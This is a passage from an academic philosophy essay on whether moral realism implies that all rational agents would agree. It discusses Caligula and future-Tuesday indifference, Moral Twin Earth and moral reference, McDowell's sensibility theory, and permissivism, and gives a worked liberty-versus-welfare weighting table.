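Street concludes that once we imagine such agents fully and make their values coherent, they seem strange but not irrational. What matters for an agent then depends on the values that agent starts with. She can say the same about Caligula without approving of him. On her view, his reason to torture people gives the rest of us no reason to help him, and we can still condemn him and lock him up.

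Chappell replies that Indy isn't indifferent to future Tuesdays in the relevant sense. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preference therefore tracks a change in what pain is like for him, which anyone would consider relevant. Chappell thinks we should imagine someone whose psychology is the same all week and who discounts Tuesdays simply because they are Tuesdays.

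To tell the two apart, he offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would cause the suffering, and on Tuesday it would, if necessary, convince Indy that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is avoiding suffering like everyone else and isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable.

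Chappell seems to be right that Indy looks sane only because his Tuesday pains are different. But Chappell doesn't find a contradiction in the man who chooses Tuesday. He says the man seems intuitively irrational, and Street could accept that the man is very strange but deny that he is irrational. If Chappell's intuition is correct, rationality requires more than good procedure.

### Whether future desires count now

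Parfit's original man, who does mind pain when Tuesday arrives, might still be making a procedural mistake. On Monday he would pay a surgeon to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he would pay to move it back, leaving him poorer with the operation still on Wednesday.

David Sobel, who criticised Smith's argument for convergence, proposed a principle in 2011 that would explain what is wrong with not caring about your own future agony. Sobel is a subjectivist, meaning he thinks people's reasons come from their desires. His principle is that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. He also thinks that being in agony involves wanting it to stop. Together, these views imply that anyone who is going to be in agony has a reason now to prevent it, even if they don't currently care. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons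 or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2019) discusses the principle at length.

Shemmer is also a subjectivist but rejects the principle. Sobel says following it serves your concerns, but this assumes that your future concerns already count, which is what he needs to prove. Sobel also points out that you are the same person over time. Shemmer answers that your birthday in ten years is *your* birthday too, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Or suppose you will lose all your intellectual interests and devote your life to getting rich, which doesn't appeal to you at all now. It isn't obvious that you already have to start working toward that fortune. Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes give us reasons now, and that this varies from person to person.

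Even if Sobel's principle is correct, it only requires agents to look after their own future selves. Caligula will never want his victims' agony to stop, so he has no future desire that could give him a reason to spare them.

### What agony is like

Parfit thought that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want, and he used this to argue against subjectivism. A person might not care about her future agony. If her reasons came only from what she wants now, she would have no reason to avoid it. But Parfit thought she does have a reason, so he concluded that reasons don't come only from what we want now.

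Street accepts that subjectivism has this consequence and denies that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. But as Shemmer notes, philosophers mostly agree that a person who is in agony has a reason to try to stop it. Parfit thinks she has this reason because agony is awful, and Sobel thinks she has it because she wants the agony to stop. Ordinary cases can't help us decide between these explanations, because nearly everyone wants to avoid agony. We have to rely on our intuitions about people who don't, such as the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, and these intuitions may not be very reliable.

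Parfit's claim seems more plausible than Street's denial of it. When you burn your hand, it seems sensible to pull it away because of how the burn feels. But this doesn't settle the case of Caligula, who may agree that his own agony is bad but deny that other people's agony gives him any reason to stop torturing them. Parfit would answer that agony is just as awful when someone else feels it. Caligula knows that, and it is why he tortures people. If he is failing to respond to a reason, he can't find this out by checking his reasoning for mistakes.

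### What the two senses do to convergence

If rationality is only procedural, convergence looks unlikely, because a coherent Caligula seems possible. But being able to imagine him doesn't prove that he is possible. We can also imagine a mathematician finding the largest prime number, which Euclid proved doesn't exist. A complete account of Caligula's beliefs might also contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed, but unlike in the case of the largest prime, nobody has given a generally accepted argument that it must.

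Agents without monstrous values might also disagree. In a comment on Chappell's post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), someone writing as Angra Mainyu imagines intelligent aliens descended from animals like orcas, and others from animals like elephants. Both might agree that pain is bad but disagree about whether it is worse for orcas to starve or to tear seals apart, and more reflection might never settle it. Chappell concedes that this should make us less confident that social beings would get the details right.

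Chappell is still a realist. He thinks agents have no general tendency to get moral questions right, and that whatever makes murder bad might equally lead someone like Caligula to approve of it. On his view, human-like beings may be lucky enough to be among the moral "elect". He therefore rejects the claim that realism implies agreement among all rational agents, at least for procedurally rational ones, and his position seems consistent.

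If rationality requires responding well to reasons, as substantive accounts hold, Caligula isn't rational, so he isn't a counterexample. But then the claim that rational agents would agree is close to true by definition, which was McGrath's complaint about trivial convergence claims. It isn't quite trivial, since reasons might allow more than one response, and an agent might respond well to reasons without having any moral theory. But it no longer implies that reflection would change anyone's values.

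Substantive standards of rationality may still be legitimate, though. Someone who thinks that past regularities are about to end would expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it always has. His predictions have failed every day of his life, but by his own method that is a reason to expect the next one to succeed. His beliefs may be consistent, but almost everyone would call him irrational. Chappell suggests that some starting points may simply be more rational than others, and that we can't always justify this without arguing in a circle. If we accept this about predicting the future, a realist can fairly ask why she needs a better justification for saying that it is irrational to ignore agony.

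A defender of the entailment claim could define rationality so that it rules out the worst starting points and leaves the rest to reasoning. If she requires only sensible predictions and concern for one's own agony, Caligula counts as rational. If she also requires concern for other people's suffering, he doesn't, and she can still make an interesting prediction, for instance that everyone who has this concern would come to agree about lying and punishment. But she has then made part of morality a condition of rationality, and her prediction doesn't cover every agent who is consistent, informed and good at reasoning.

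### Meeting moral aliens

Thomas Grundmann (2020) calls people who radically disagree with us about morality *moral aliens*. They aren't obviously incoherent, and their views seem to have rational support from their own perspective. Realists usually want to say we should keep our moral beliefs if we meet such people. But realists also think that we and the aliens are trying to discover the same facts, and our evidence seems no better than theirs, so it looks as though realists should suspend judgment. Anti-realists can avoid this conclusion because they needn't think there is a common fact that one side has missed.

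Grundmann answers that we can't make sense of treating moral aliens as our epistemic peers. Only disagreement with peers would give us a reason to suspend judgment, so meeting moral aliens gives us no reason to revise our beliefs.

A fully rational Caligula plausibly isn't our peer on moral questions. You might trust a colleague's arithmetic as much as your own because the two of you have usually got the same answers, or because a calculator has confirmed hers. But Caligula gets nearly every moral question wrong by our standards, and we have no independent way to check his answers. His skill at logic doesn't make his moral views more trustworthy, because he could be just as good at logic whether or not those views were true.

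However, without a neutral test, we also can't show that the aliens are less reliable than we are unless we rely on the moral beliefs they reject. Someone who thinks we need independent grounds for trusting our own judgment will say we should still be worried. Grundmann's answer works better for people who think we can trust our moral beliefs until we have a good reason not to.

Grundmann's answer also doesn't bring the two sides closer to agreement. The aliens can use the same argument to conclude that we aren't their peers, and so keep their moral beliefs. If realism is true, at most one side is right about any question on which they contradict each other, but the argument gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

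## Would agents of different origins mean the same thing by "good"?

Moral aliens can disagree with us only if they are talking about the same thing. If Jones says "the president is a crook" and Smith, who lives in another country, says "the president isn't a crook", both can be right. They contradict each other only if "the president" refers to the same person for both. Likewise, Ruth and the Martian disagree about whether cruelty is wrong only if her word "wrong" and his nearest equivalent refer to the same property. Philosophers call this co-reference.

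If two communities' moral words referred to different things, each community could believe only truths and still never agree, as in the world where Ruth's "wrong" referred to causing needless suffering and the Martian's nearest word referred to breaking a promise. More evidence and reflection wouldn't bring their moral beliefs together, because neither side would have a false belief to correct.

Realism, as defined here, doesn't guarantee that everyone uses "good" to refer to the same property, but many realists assume it. Richard Boyd wrote that there is "a single objective property which we're all talking about" when we call things morally good. Horn (2014), in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, treats this co-reference as one of realism's commitments and thinks we have excellent reason to doubt it when people disagree about fundamental moral questions. Whether he is right depends on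 what makes a word refer to one property and not another.

### Hare's speakers and Boyd's theory

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Richard Hare described several groups of speakers who apply "good" to different people and actions, using criteria that barely overlap, but who all use the word to commend. Suppose one group calls merciful people good and another calls ruthless people good. They don't seem to have the same property in mind, but if they argued about whether a ruthless general was a good man, we wouldn't think they had misunderstood each other, because one side would be commending him and the other refusing to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare took such cases to suggest that moral disagreements are clashes of commands rather than beliefs.

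Hare's argument works only if people who apply a word very differently must be referring to different things. This is plausible if we interpret people *charitably*, which means taking their words to refer to whatever makes most of what they say true. But a realist can say that a word can refer to something even if most of what the speaker says about it is false. For example, someone who thinks whales are fish is talking about the same animals as someone who knows they are mammals.

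Boyd gave realists a theory of this kind in 1988. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing it was H2O, and some of their beliefs about it were false. They were still talking about H2O, because that was what they drank, washed in and gradually learned about. Boyd thought moral words work similarly. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of that property. These processes include ways of recognising easy cases, passing on true beliefs and deferring to experts. Boyd said that such a property *causally regulates* people's use of the word.

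Boyd suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both refer to this cluster, even though the slaveholder is badly mistaken about it. This explains how humans who disagree can mean the same thing by "good". But the theory makes a word's reference depend on the causal history of its use, and a species with other needs would have a different history, so it might use "good" to refer to something else.

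### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes seems just like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling says "water isn't H2O", both are right, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, return to Moral Twin Earth, a planet they had introduced a few years earlier. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They consider what is right when deciding how to act, and are generally motivated to do it. Suppose that on Earth the consequences of acts regulate the use of "right", so the word tracks whatever produces the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, duties regulate it, so the word tracks whatever conforms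 to certain rules, even when breaking them would make people happier.

Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't. On Boyd's theory, the Earthling's word "right" refers to producing the most happiness, and the Twin Earthling's refers to conforming to the rules. Both statements can be true, so these two disagree no more than the two people who were talking about water. But they seem to disagree. If we told them they were discussing different properties, they would probably still want to argue about whether the surgeon should kill the patient. Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd's theory is wrong about moral words.

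In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons compare humans with Martians. They suppose, though they don't believe it, that all humans would accept a single theory based on consequences in the best possible reflective equilibrium. They also suppose that Martians would accept a theory based on duties in theirs. Horgan and Timmons think that humans and Martians who lived together would translate each other's moral words and debate morality. They call it "chauvinistic" to make the theory humans would accept part of the meaning of moral words.

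This example threatens the entailment claim whether or not Boyd is right about reference. If he is right, both species end up with true but different moral beliefs. If he is wrong and the two species contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken even after ideal reflection. A defender of the entailment claim has to deny that such a case is possible. As with Caligula, being able to imagine it doesn't prove that it is possible.

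They also apply the objection to humans. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether governments may spend money on welfare, and more reflection probably wouldn't have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory implies that they meant different things by the word and weren't really disagreeing. That is harder to believe of two colleagues than of humans and Martians.

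*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd by pointing out that his theory already requires people to have some ability to find out about the property they refer to. Given this requirement, either the same property regulates "good" on both planets, or the planets differ so much that it is no longer clear that their inhabitants mean the same thing by it. This weakens the objection to Boyd, but it doesn't help show that all rational agents are talking about the same thing, since the Martians may be that different from us.

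### How realists try to secure a shared subject

Realists who want to say that the Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree need a theory on which whatever makes them seem to disagree also makes their words refer to the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral disagreement adds that the theory should apply outside ethics, or it may look ad hoc.

Ralph Wedgwood's solution (2001) is *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a word's meaning depends on the part it plays in reasoning. For moral words, this might include how judging an act right bears on deciding to do it. "Right" plays this part on both planets, so it refers to the same property on both, and people on at least one planet are wrong about which acts have it.

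In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams gives a related explanation, which Dogramaci (2021) discusses in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*. Williams thinks the correct interpretation of people is the one that makes their beliefs and actions as rational as possible. To illustrate, he supposes that Kant's moral theory is true and that a concept is the concept of wrongness if people blame others directly because of judgments that use it. Sally thinks carefully about morality, talks it over with people she trusts and concludes that an act is wrong if it fails to maximise happiness. She blames people for acts she judges wrong, so the interpretation that makes her most rational is that she is thinking about wrongness but has a false theory of it.

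On Boyd's theory, people tend in the long run to be roughly right about the property they refer to, but communities with different histories may refer to different properties. On conceptual role semantics, a word's role in reasoning determines what it refers to, so Ruth and the Martian can refer to the same property despite their different histories, but nothing guarantees that the Martian will ever be right about it. Conceptual role semantics therefore supports the premise that moral words have a shared meaning, but not the premise that every kind of agent can discover the moral truths.

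Williams's explanation also doesn't cover everyone. Suzy goes straight from "this fails to maximise happiness" to "this is wrong", without theory or reflection. Williams accepts that it is indeterminate whether she is thinking about wrongness, but considers her an oddity. Dogramaci thinks ordinary people are more like Suzy than Sally. People don't consult a moral theory before eating a pork chop, for instance. If Dogramaci is right, then for many people who clash over morality, Williams hasn't shown that they really contradict each other.

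Other realists appeal to *reference magnetism*, an idea from David Lewis. Some properties mark real divisions in the world, and words tend to refer to these "elite" or "natural" properties even when people's use of the words doesn't quite fit them. People who mistook pyrite for gold still used "gold" to refer to gold, not to anything yellow and shiny. Mark van Roojen applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, as did Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson in 2016. Mokriski (2020) explains in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* that an elite moral property could make our words and our twins' words refer to the same thing even though we use them differently.

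Reference magnetism applies to words in general, so it isn't an ad hoc theory of moral words. But realists who use it need a moral property that is more natural than its rivals, and it isn't obvious that producing happiness is a more natural property than keeping to one's duties, or the reverse. Also, words only tend to refer to natural properties, so a community that used "right" differently enough from us might still refer to something else. That may not matter for the Twin Earthlings, who are nearly human, but it could for a species with very different needs and feelings.

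Realists can also accept that people on the two planets use "right" to refer to different properties, and explain why they still seem to disagree. David Merli suggested in 2002 that they disagree about which property "right" should refer to. Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet, for example, mostly agreed about its size and orbit and were arguing about how to use the word. But the two groups may also use "should" to refer to different properties, and then the same problem arises for "should". Realists could instead say that the two groups want incompatible things. This is consistent with realism, but it uses the expressivist's explanation of why people seem to disagree.

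### Whose "ought" should guide action?

Matti Eklund raises a further worry in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose another community has a concept that guides its members' actions just as "ought" guides ours but picks out different acts. It is then hard even to ask what could make our concept the right one to use. If we ask which concept we *ought* to use, we can correctly answer "ours", but the other community can give the same answer about its own concept, just as correctly, in its own sense of "ought".

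In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the facts about both concepts. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five and that she "ought-twin" not to, but she still has to decide whether to kill. Clarke-Doane thinks no theory of reference could help her, because finding out which property "ought" refers to doesn't settle what to do.

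He also doubts that the naturalness of a property could settle the question, and borrows an example from Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more natural property because, say, all the food it likes contains the same chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that this community has better taste.

A realist could answer that judging that you ought to do something *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if the judgment is only a belief about a fact, the same problem arises, since the other community can have its own kind of "settling". If the judgment includes a commitment to act, the problem does not recur, but then knowledge of facts is not what settled the matter, as expressivists think. Dogramaci thinks that "the right concepts" means nothing beyond what our word "right" already means, so he sees no deeper question to answer.

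Dogramaci's reply seems good enough if we are asking whether our moral beliefs are true, because they don't become false when another community has a different concept. But it doesn't help Ruth persuade the Martian. They could learn each other's concepts and agree about every fact that either concept describes, yet still disagree about whether to close the arenas.

### Street's lottery

Sharon Street presented a "Darwinian dilemma" for moral realism in 2006. Natural selection has strongly influenced our moral judgments. If this influence had nothing to do with the moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our judgments were mostly true. If realists reply that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation. Street argues that a better explanation is that making certain judgments simply helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.

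Street shows how different our moral judgments could have been by listing some we don't make, such as that infanticide is laudable, that plants are worth more than humans, and that we have reason to scream at purple things. If creatures on most possible evolutionary paths would hold false moral beliefs, we have probably lost what she calls the normative lottery.

Dogramaci points out that Street's argument works only if creatures that evolved differently would contradict us, which requires them to share our concepts. Street needs to argue that they would share them, since evolution would influence their concepts as well as their beliefs. Dogramaci compares moral concepts with concepts of food. The Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and none about olives, and the reverse was true of the ancient Egyptians. Evolution and local conditions explain both sets of beliefs, but nobody concludes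 that the beliefs are probably false.

Dogramaci proposes that each moral community has its own concepts, which pick out the things its members typically apply them to. He links concepts to communities because individuals defer to the people around them, so a racist congressman can't make his views true by using "wrong" in his own way. Unlike a relativist, Dogramaci doesn't think that Caligula's reasons depend on Caligula's values. Our claim that Caligula has a reason not to torture people uses our concepts but is true whatever he values, just as "snow is white" is a sentence of English but isn't about English. Boyd similarly thought that if communities' moral words referred to different properties, the properties each community investigated would still be independent of its beliefs.

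Dogramaci argues that some of the most attractive theories of reference don't support the assumption that there is disagreement, though he doesn't claim to prove that there is none. He admits to having no firm intuition about whether Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed over cutting the heart out of a human sacrifice. Anyone who finds the disagreement on Moral Twin Earth obvious will take his argument as a reason to reject those theories. His proposal also has the uncomfortable consequence that, if the ancient Greeks were a separate moral community, they may have spoken truly when they called their slavery permissible, even though we speak truly when we call it wrong.

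If Dogramaci is right, Martians who evolved separately and approve of causing pain for amusement aren't unlucky in their moral beliefs, and neither are we. Both species could have moral knowledge, each about its own subject, and they wouldn't reach the same moral beliefs even under ideal conditions. His defense of realism against Street's argument therefore undermines the claim that realism entails agreement. By contrast, a Martian who grew up on Earth and deferred to the people around him would presumably acquire our concept of wrongness. If he then said that causing pain for amusement wasn't wrong, he would be contradicting Ruth and would be mistaken.

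## Could some moral facts be visible only to creatures with human-like feelings?

Even if Ruth and the Martian mean the same thing by "wrong" and reason equally well, the Martian might be unable to see that cruelty is wrong because he lacks some of her feelings. Similarly, someone born without colour vision can't see that a tomato is red, however well he reasons. In the 1980s, John McDowell and David Wiggins argued that moral qualities are like colours in some respects, a view philosophers now call *sensibility theory*. If they are right, a perfectly rational agent might miss some moral facts because it lacks the right emotions.

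### How values might resemble colours

McDowell (1985), in *Values and Secondary Qualities*, agreed with Mackie that people who judge something good or bad believe they are noticing a feature of the world, but denied that this belief is always mistaken. Mackie expected real values to be like shapes, which objects have regardless of how they appear to anyone, whereas McDowell compared values to colours.

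A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal vision in good light. It is still red in a dark cupboard, and someone who thinks it is grey is mistaken. But we can't explain what redness is without mentioning how things look to creatures with eyes like ours. McDowell and Wiggins thought that wrongness might similarly be a real feature of cruelty that we can't explain without mentioning human feelings.

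In the general form that Vallentyne (1995) gives for response-dependent accounts in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, something has a quality if any being of a certain sort would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. For wrongness, the response might be disapproval. He adds that such an account is trivial unless we restrict which beings count. We could say that a thing is square if a perfect square-detector would see it as square, but nobody thinks this makes shapes depend on detectors. An account of wrongness that appealed to perfect judges of wrongness would be as trivial as the convergence claims that McGrath criticised.

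### Causing a response and deserving one

Suppose a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torture. If wrongness depended on people's responses just as redness does, torture would then stop being wrong, but almost nobody believes it would.

McDowell avoids this result because he thinks wrongness differs from colour in this respect. A red thing only has to cause a certain experience, whereas a wrong act has to *merit* disapproval. In *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, Cuneo (2001) describes moral qualities, on this view, as "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". Danger is similar. A charging bull merits fear even if the person in its path is too drunk to feel any, and a harmless spider doesn't merit it however many people it frightens. So neither the Martian's enjoyment of cruelty nor unanimous human approval would show that cruelty is all right.

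Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* describes, in verse, another difference between values and colours. We can change a thing's colour by putting a layer of paint between it and the viewer, but nothing seems to do the same for an injustice. A good publicist can change how the injustice looks, but it stays just as unjust. McDowell could accept this, since he never claimed that values are like colours in every way.

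### Circles and siblings

If a wrong act is one that merits disapproval, we need to know what distinguishes disapproval from other unpleasant feelings, such as the discomfort of watching surgery. The obvious answer, that disapproval is what we feel when we find something wrong, makes the account circular, because it already uses disapproval to explain wrongness.

Wiggins accepted that his account was circular and replied that the account of colour is too. If we ask which experience red things cause, the best answer is the experience of seeing something red. We still learn from this that redness has to do with how things look.

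McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, gives a fuller answer by considering what makes things funny. He questions the view that nothing is funny in itself and we project our amusement onto things, asking what we would be projecting. It can't be an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh out of embarrassment. And if we can identify amusement only as the state of finding something funny, we can't explain funniness as a projection of it. Simon Blackburn, who holds a similar view about ethics, says that realists take moral features to be the parents of our feelings, while his side takes them to be the children. McDowell suggests that the feeling and the feature may instead be siblings, with neither prior to the other.

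This "no-priority" view doesn't automatically make moral claims true. If everyone came to prefer the same flavour of ice cream, their tastes would coincide, but they wouldn't have agreed on a truth. McDowell thinks that to claim truth for ethics, we have to show that some moral responses have better reasons behind them than others, and that giving someone reasons differs from manipulating them. We may use our other moral concepts to show this. Ruth might decide, for example, that her contempt for beggars is unfair, which is itself a moral judgment. She can question any of her moral judgments, but only while relying on others.

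That seems a sensible way for Ruth to improve her moral views. But a Martian with neither the feelings nor the concepts that go with them would find it hard to begin, because it would have nothing to correct.

### Which reasons show that a feeling is merited?

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have criticised sensibility theory since 2000, though they also think that some values depend on human emotions. One of their complaints is that "merit" is ambiguous. McDowell himself notes that a joke in bad taste can be extremely funny. We may have a good moral reason not to be amused by it, but this is no reason to think it isn't funny.

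In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson discuss Ben, who is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants. Beth tells him he shouldn't be, because he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, since it doesn't bear on whether his shame is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* calls distinguishing the right kind of reason from the wrong kind the central outstanding problem for theories that define value in terms of fitting attitudes.

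The problem affects wrongness too. If a tyrant will kill hostages unless you approve of his cruelty, you have an excellent reason to approve of it, but it doesn't merit approval. A sensibility theorist will want to count only reasons that bear on whether the cruelty is wrong. That is surely correct, but it relies on the notion of wrongness that the theory was meant to clarify, so the circularity is not as harmless as Wiggins suggested.

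D'Arms and Jacobson also doubt that feelings and values always have to be explained in terms of each other. They think emotions such as amusement, fear and shame are natural parts of human psychology, which we can identify without using concepts such as "funny". Someone can be afraid of flying while firmly believing that it isn't dangerous, so her fear can't simply be the belief that it is. If this is right, people with very different standards of what is funny still have amusement in common, which gives them a shared subject to argue about. A species that never felt amusement would not share that subject.

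It is harder to say which natural emotion could do the same for wrongness, since people condemn acts with anger, disgust or hardly any feeling. Even for the values the project fits best, *The alchemists* (2025) questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson can both ground values in facts about human sentiments and treat those values as fundamental.

### Fixing the truth by the feelings humans actually have

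Another way to deal with the atmosphere that makes everyone approve of torture is what philosophers call *rigidification*. On this approach, an act is wrong if humans *as they actually are* would disapprove of it under good conditions, and this standard applies to every possible situation, including ones where humans have changed.

Vallentyne compares "wrong" to "water", which refers to the liquid in our own rivers and not to the one on Twin Earth. Similarly, the altered humans' approval of torture is irrelevant to whether torture is wrong, because their responses don't fix what "wrong" refers to.

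McDowell adds that "as we are" mustn't mean "with the opinions we have now", because our understanding of values is still developing. We should instead hold fixed our ability to respond to good reasons. Otherwise, people in a slave-owning society could have made slavery permissible by fixing the moral standard to the opinions they held at the time.

Any agreement that rigidification secures is limited to us. The Martian can tie his own moral word to the responses Martians actually have, and then he and Ruth no longer contradict each other. Humans may not all respond alike either. Vallentyne accepts that if the relevant people still differ about some form of affirmative action, it may be neither permissible nor impermissible, and he thinks a theory can survive a few such cases but not many.

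It is also unclear why anyone else should care about our responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism notes that stealing a newspaper has endless properties that depend on how some group would respond to it. Drunken Vikings would cheer it, for example, and zealous samurai would think it dishonourable. Calling one of these properties "wrongness" doesn't make it matter. Ruth can say that she cares about human disapproval because she shares it, but the Martian can't give that answer.

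### Is this still realism?

Sensibility theory can count as moral realism by the definition we have been using, because if cruelty merits disapproval, it does so whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. McDowell says the truth he defends is simply truth, not truth for some people that might be falsehood for others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism lists "merits approval" among the ways goodness might depend on minds, so some philosophers would call McDowell an anti-realist.

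Vallentyne thinks that rigidified accounts are plainly a form of objectivism. If what humans actually disapprove of is, say, the failure to maximise happiness, then wrongness just is that failure. Our feelings helped us pick out the property, but it would exist without them, just as water would have its chemical structure if nobody drank it.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell can either keep his realism or answer Mackie, but not both. Mackie found it incredible that anything in the world could have a built-in power to motivate people. If the feelings we actually have determine what is valuable, the values may be real, but creatures with different feelings could encounter them without caring. If values instead vary with the feelings of whoever is responding, their link with motivation is secure, but they no longer seem independent of us.

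McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, answers that Mackie was attacking a narrower idea, that a value would motivate anyone who *recognised* it. Creatures who can't recognise a value aren't counterexamples to that idea, and McDowell calls it "crazy" to expect values to affect the desires of someone who is blind to them. This seems a good reply to López de Sa, but it means abandoning any suggestion that all rational agents would respond to the same values.

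### A Martian without compassion

Suppose the Martian is in ideal conditions but has no compassion, shame or resentment. A sensibility theorist could describe him in at least three ways.

**He is blind to the moral facts.** This description fits McDowell's view best. McDowell writes that if we couldn't recognise values, no amount of reflection would bring our motives into line with them. He also thinks that someone can blamelessly fail to see that a good argument is good, so knowing the truth doesn't guarantee an end to dispute. If this description is right, realism is true but doesn't imply that all rational agents would come to agree. The Martian can reply that Ruth's feelings make her see something that isn't there, and she still has no independent test to prove him wrong.

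**The Martian might have moral facts of his own.** If he has feelings that we lack, some things might merit those feelings, and we would be unable to see that they do, just as we can't see the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers. We and the Martian would then have different moral beliefs, even if neither side was mistaken. But if his feelings are nothing like compassion, shame or resentment, we can reasonably ask why we should call the corresponding facts *moral*.

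**The Martian could learn our moral facts by studying us.** A colour-blind physicist can measure the light a tomato reflects and predict that people will call it red. Similarly, under ideal conditions, the Martian would know how every human would respond to every act. If wrongness is simply whatever humans, as they actually are, would disapprove of, he could work out which acts are wrong without feeling anything, and he and Ruth would agree about all of them.

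The third description gives defenders of the entailment claim the agreement they want, but they may not like how it comes about. The Martian would accept "cruelty is wrong" as a fact about what humans dislike, much as Ruth might accept that a certain smell repels mosquitoes. If McDowell is right that wrongness is about what merits disapproval, the Martian could predict exactly how humans would respond and still not know whether their response was merited. He could take Ruth's word for it, but he would need some reason to trust her when he can't check her answers. So the more easily he can learn the moral facts from human psychology, the less they look like the facts realists had in mind.

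Some realists who think moral facts are completely independent of us still tie our access to them to human nature. Erik Wielenberg suggests that we can perceive moral truths because human children depend on adults for so long, which led our ancestors to form couples and share childcare. Searle (2015), in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, objects that humans might then be the only species in the universe that can perceive moral truth. He thinks we should be suspicious of a view that puts us back at the centre of things, and he hopes that moral truths are more like mathematical ones. This doesn't refute Wielenberg, since some abilities really are rare, but it adds to Parfit's worry about treating ourselves as special.

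### Could reason do it alone?

Henry Sidgwick thought that some moral truths are rather like mathematical ones. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that we can know a few very general moral principles just by thinking about them clearly. One is that something doesn't matter less merely because it happens later. Another is that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's.

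Neither principle seems to require compassion. Suppose the Martian can feel pain and knows that his own pain is bad. If he then sees that there is nothing special about his being the one who suffers, he can conclude that Ruth's pain is bad too. He would have reached a moral truth without feeling any sympathy for her.

But the Martian can resist, as Caligula could, by saying that his pain is bad only *for him*. Sidgwick admitted that an egoist this careful can't be argued out of his position. Like the conciliationists, he also thought that disagreement with a peer undermines certainty, so a careful, fully rational egoist would give Sidgwick reason to be less confident in his own view.

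The Martian would also need to know more than Sidgwick's principles. He could know that each individual's good counts equally without knowing whether a joke was humiliating, whether an apology was sincere enough or whether a friend's silence was a betrayal. McDowell's view is most plausible for judgments like these, since it is hard to see how someone who had never felt shame could reliably tell teasing from humiliation. It is much less plausible for the claim that agony is bad, which a creature might know from its own agony without having any of the feelings that humans have for one another.

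## Could there be more than one correct moral outlook?

Careful people can agree that agony is bad and still disagree about how much liberty people should give up for the sake of welfare. Some might conclude that more than one answer is right, which could mean three things. The evidence might make more than one belief reasonable, although only one is true. The question might have no answer. Or several complete moral outlooks might be equally correct.

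Suppose Ruth meets a Martian who agrees with her about cruelty. They both judge policies by scoring their effects on liberty and welfare from −10 to +10, and they agree on all the scores. But Ruth gives liberty 60% of the weight and welfare 40%, and the Martian does the reverse. Each approves of a policy if its weighted total is above zero.

| Policy | Liberty | Welfare | Ruth's total | The Martian's total |
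|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailing critics of the government | −9 | −2 | −6.2 | −4.8 |
| Compulsory seat belts | −1 | +8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| Compulsory saving for old age | −4 | +5 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Legalising a risky drug | +5 | −4 | +1.4 | −0.4 |

They agree about the clear cases. When a policy reduces liberty, they disagree about it only if the welfare gain is between two-thirds and one and a half times the loss of liberty. Nobody can measure liberty this precisely, but the numbers help show what each of the three ideas implies about a close case such as compulsory saving.

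### One true answer, two reasonable beliefs

Ruth's weighting may be the true one, but nothing the Martian knows shows this, and he has weighed what he knows sensibly. If it is the true one and permissivism is right, he is wrong without being unreasonable. Permissivists can therefore reject Tolhurst's argument that no moral belief is justified.

Permissivism is compatible with realism, because realism concerns which moral claims are true, not which beliefs are reasonable. If moral evidence is permissive, we should expect wide disagreement to persist even after good reflection, though someone in each dispute is mistaken.

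Permissivism is also a view about beliefs, not acts. *Permissiveness in Morality and Epistemology* points out that morality often permits a person several options, while one person's evidence rarely permits several responses. If Ruth may give her spare money to either of two charities, the Martian can agree that she may, so this kind of freedom gives them no reason to disagree.

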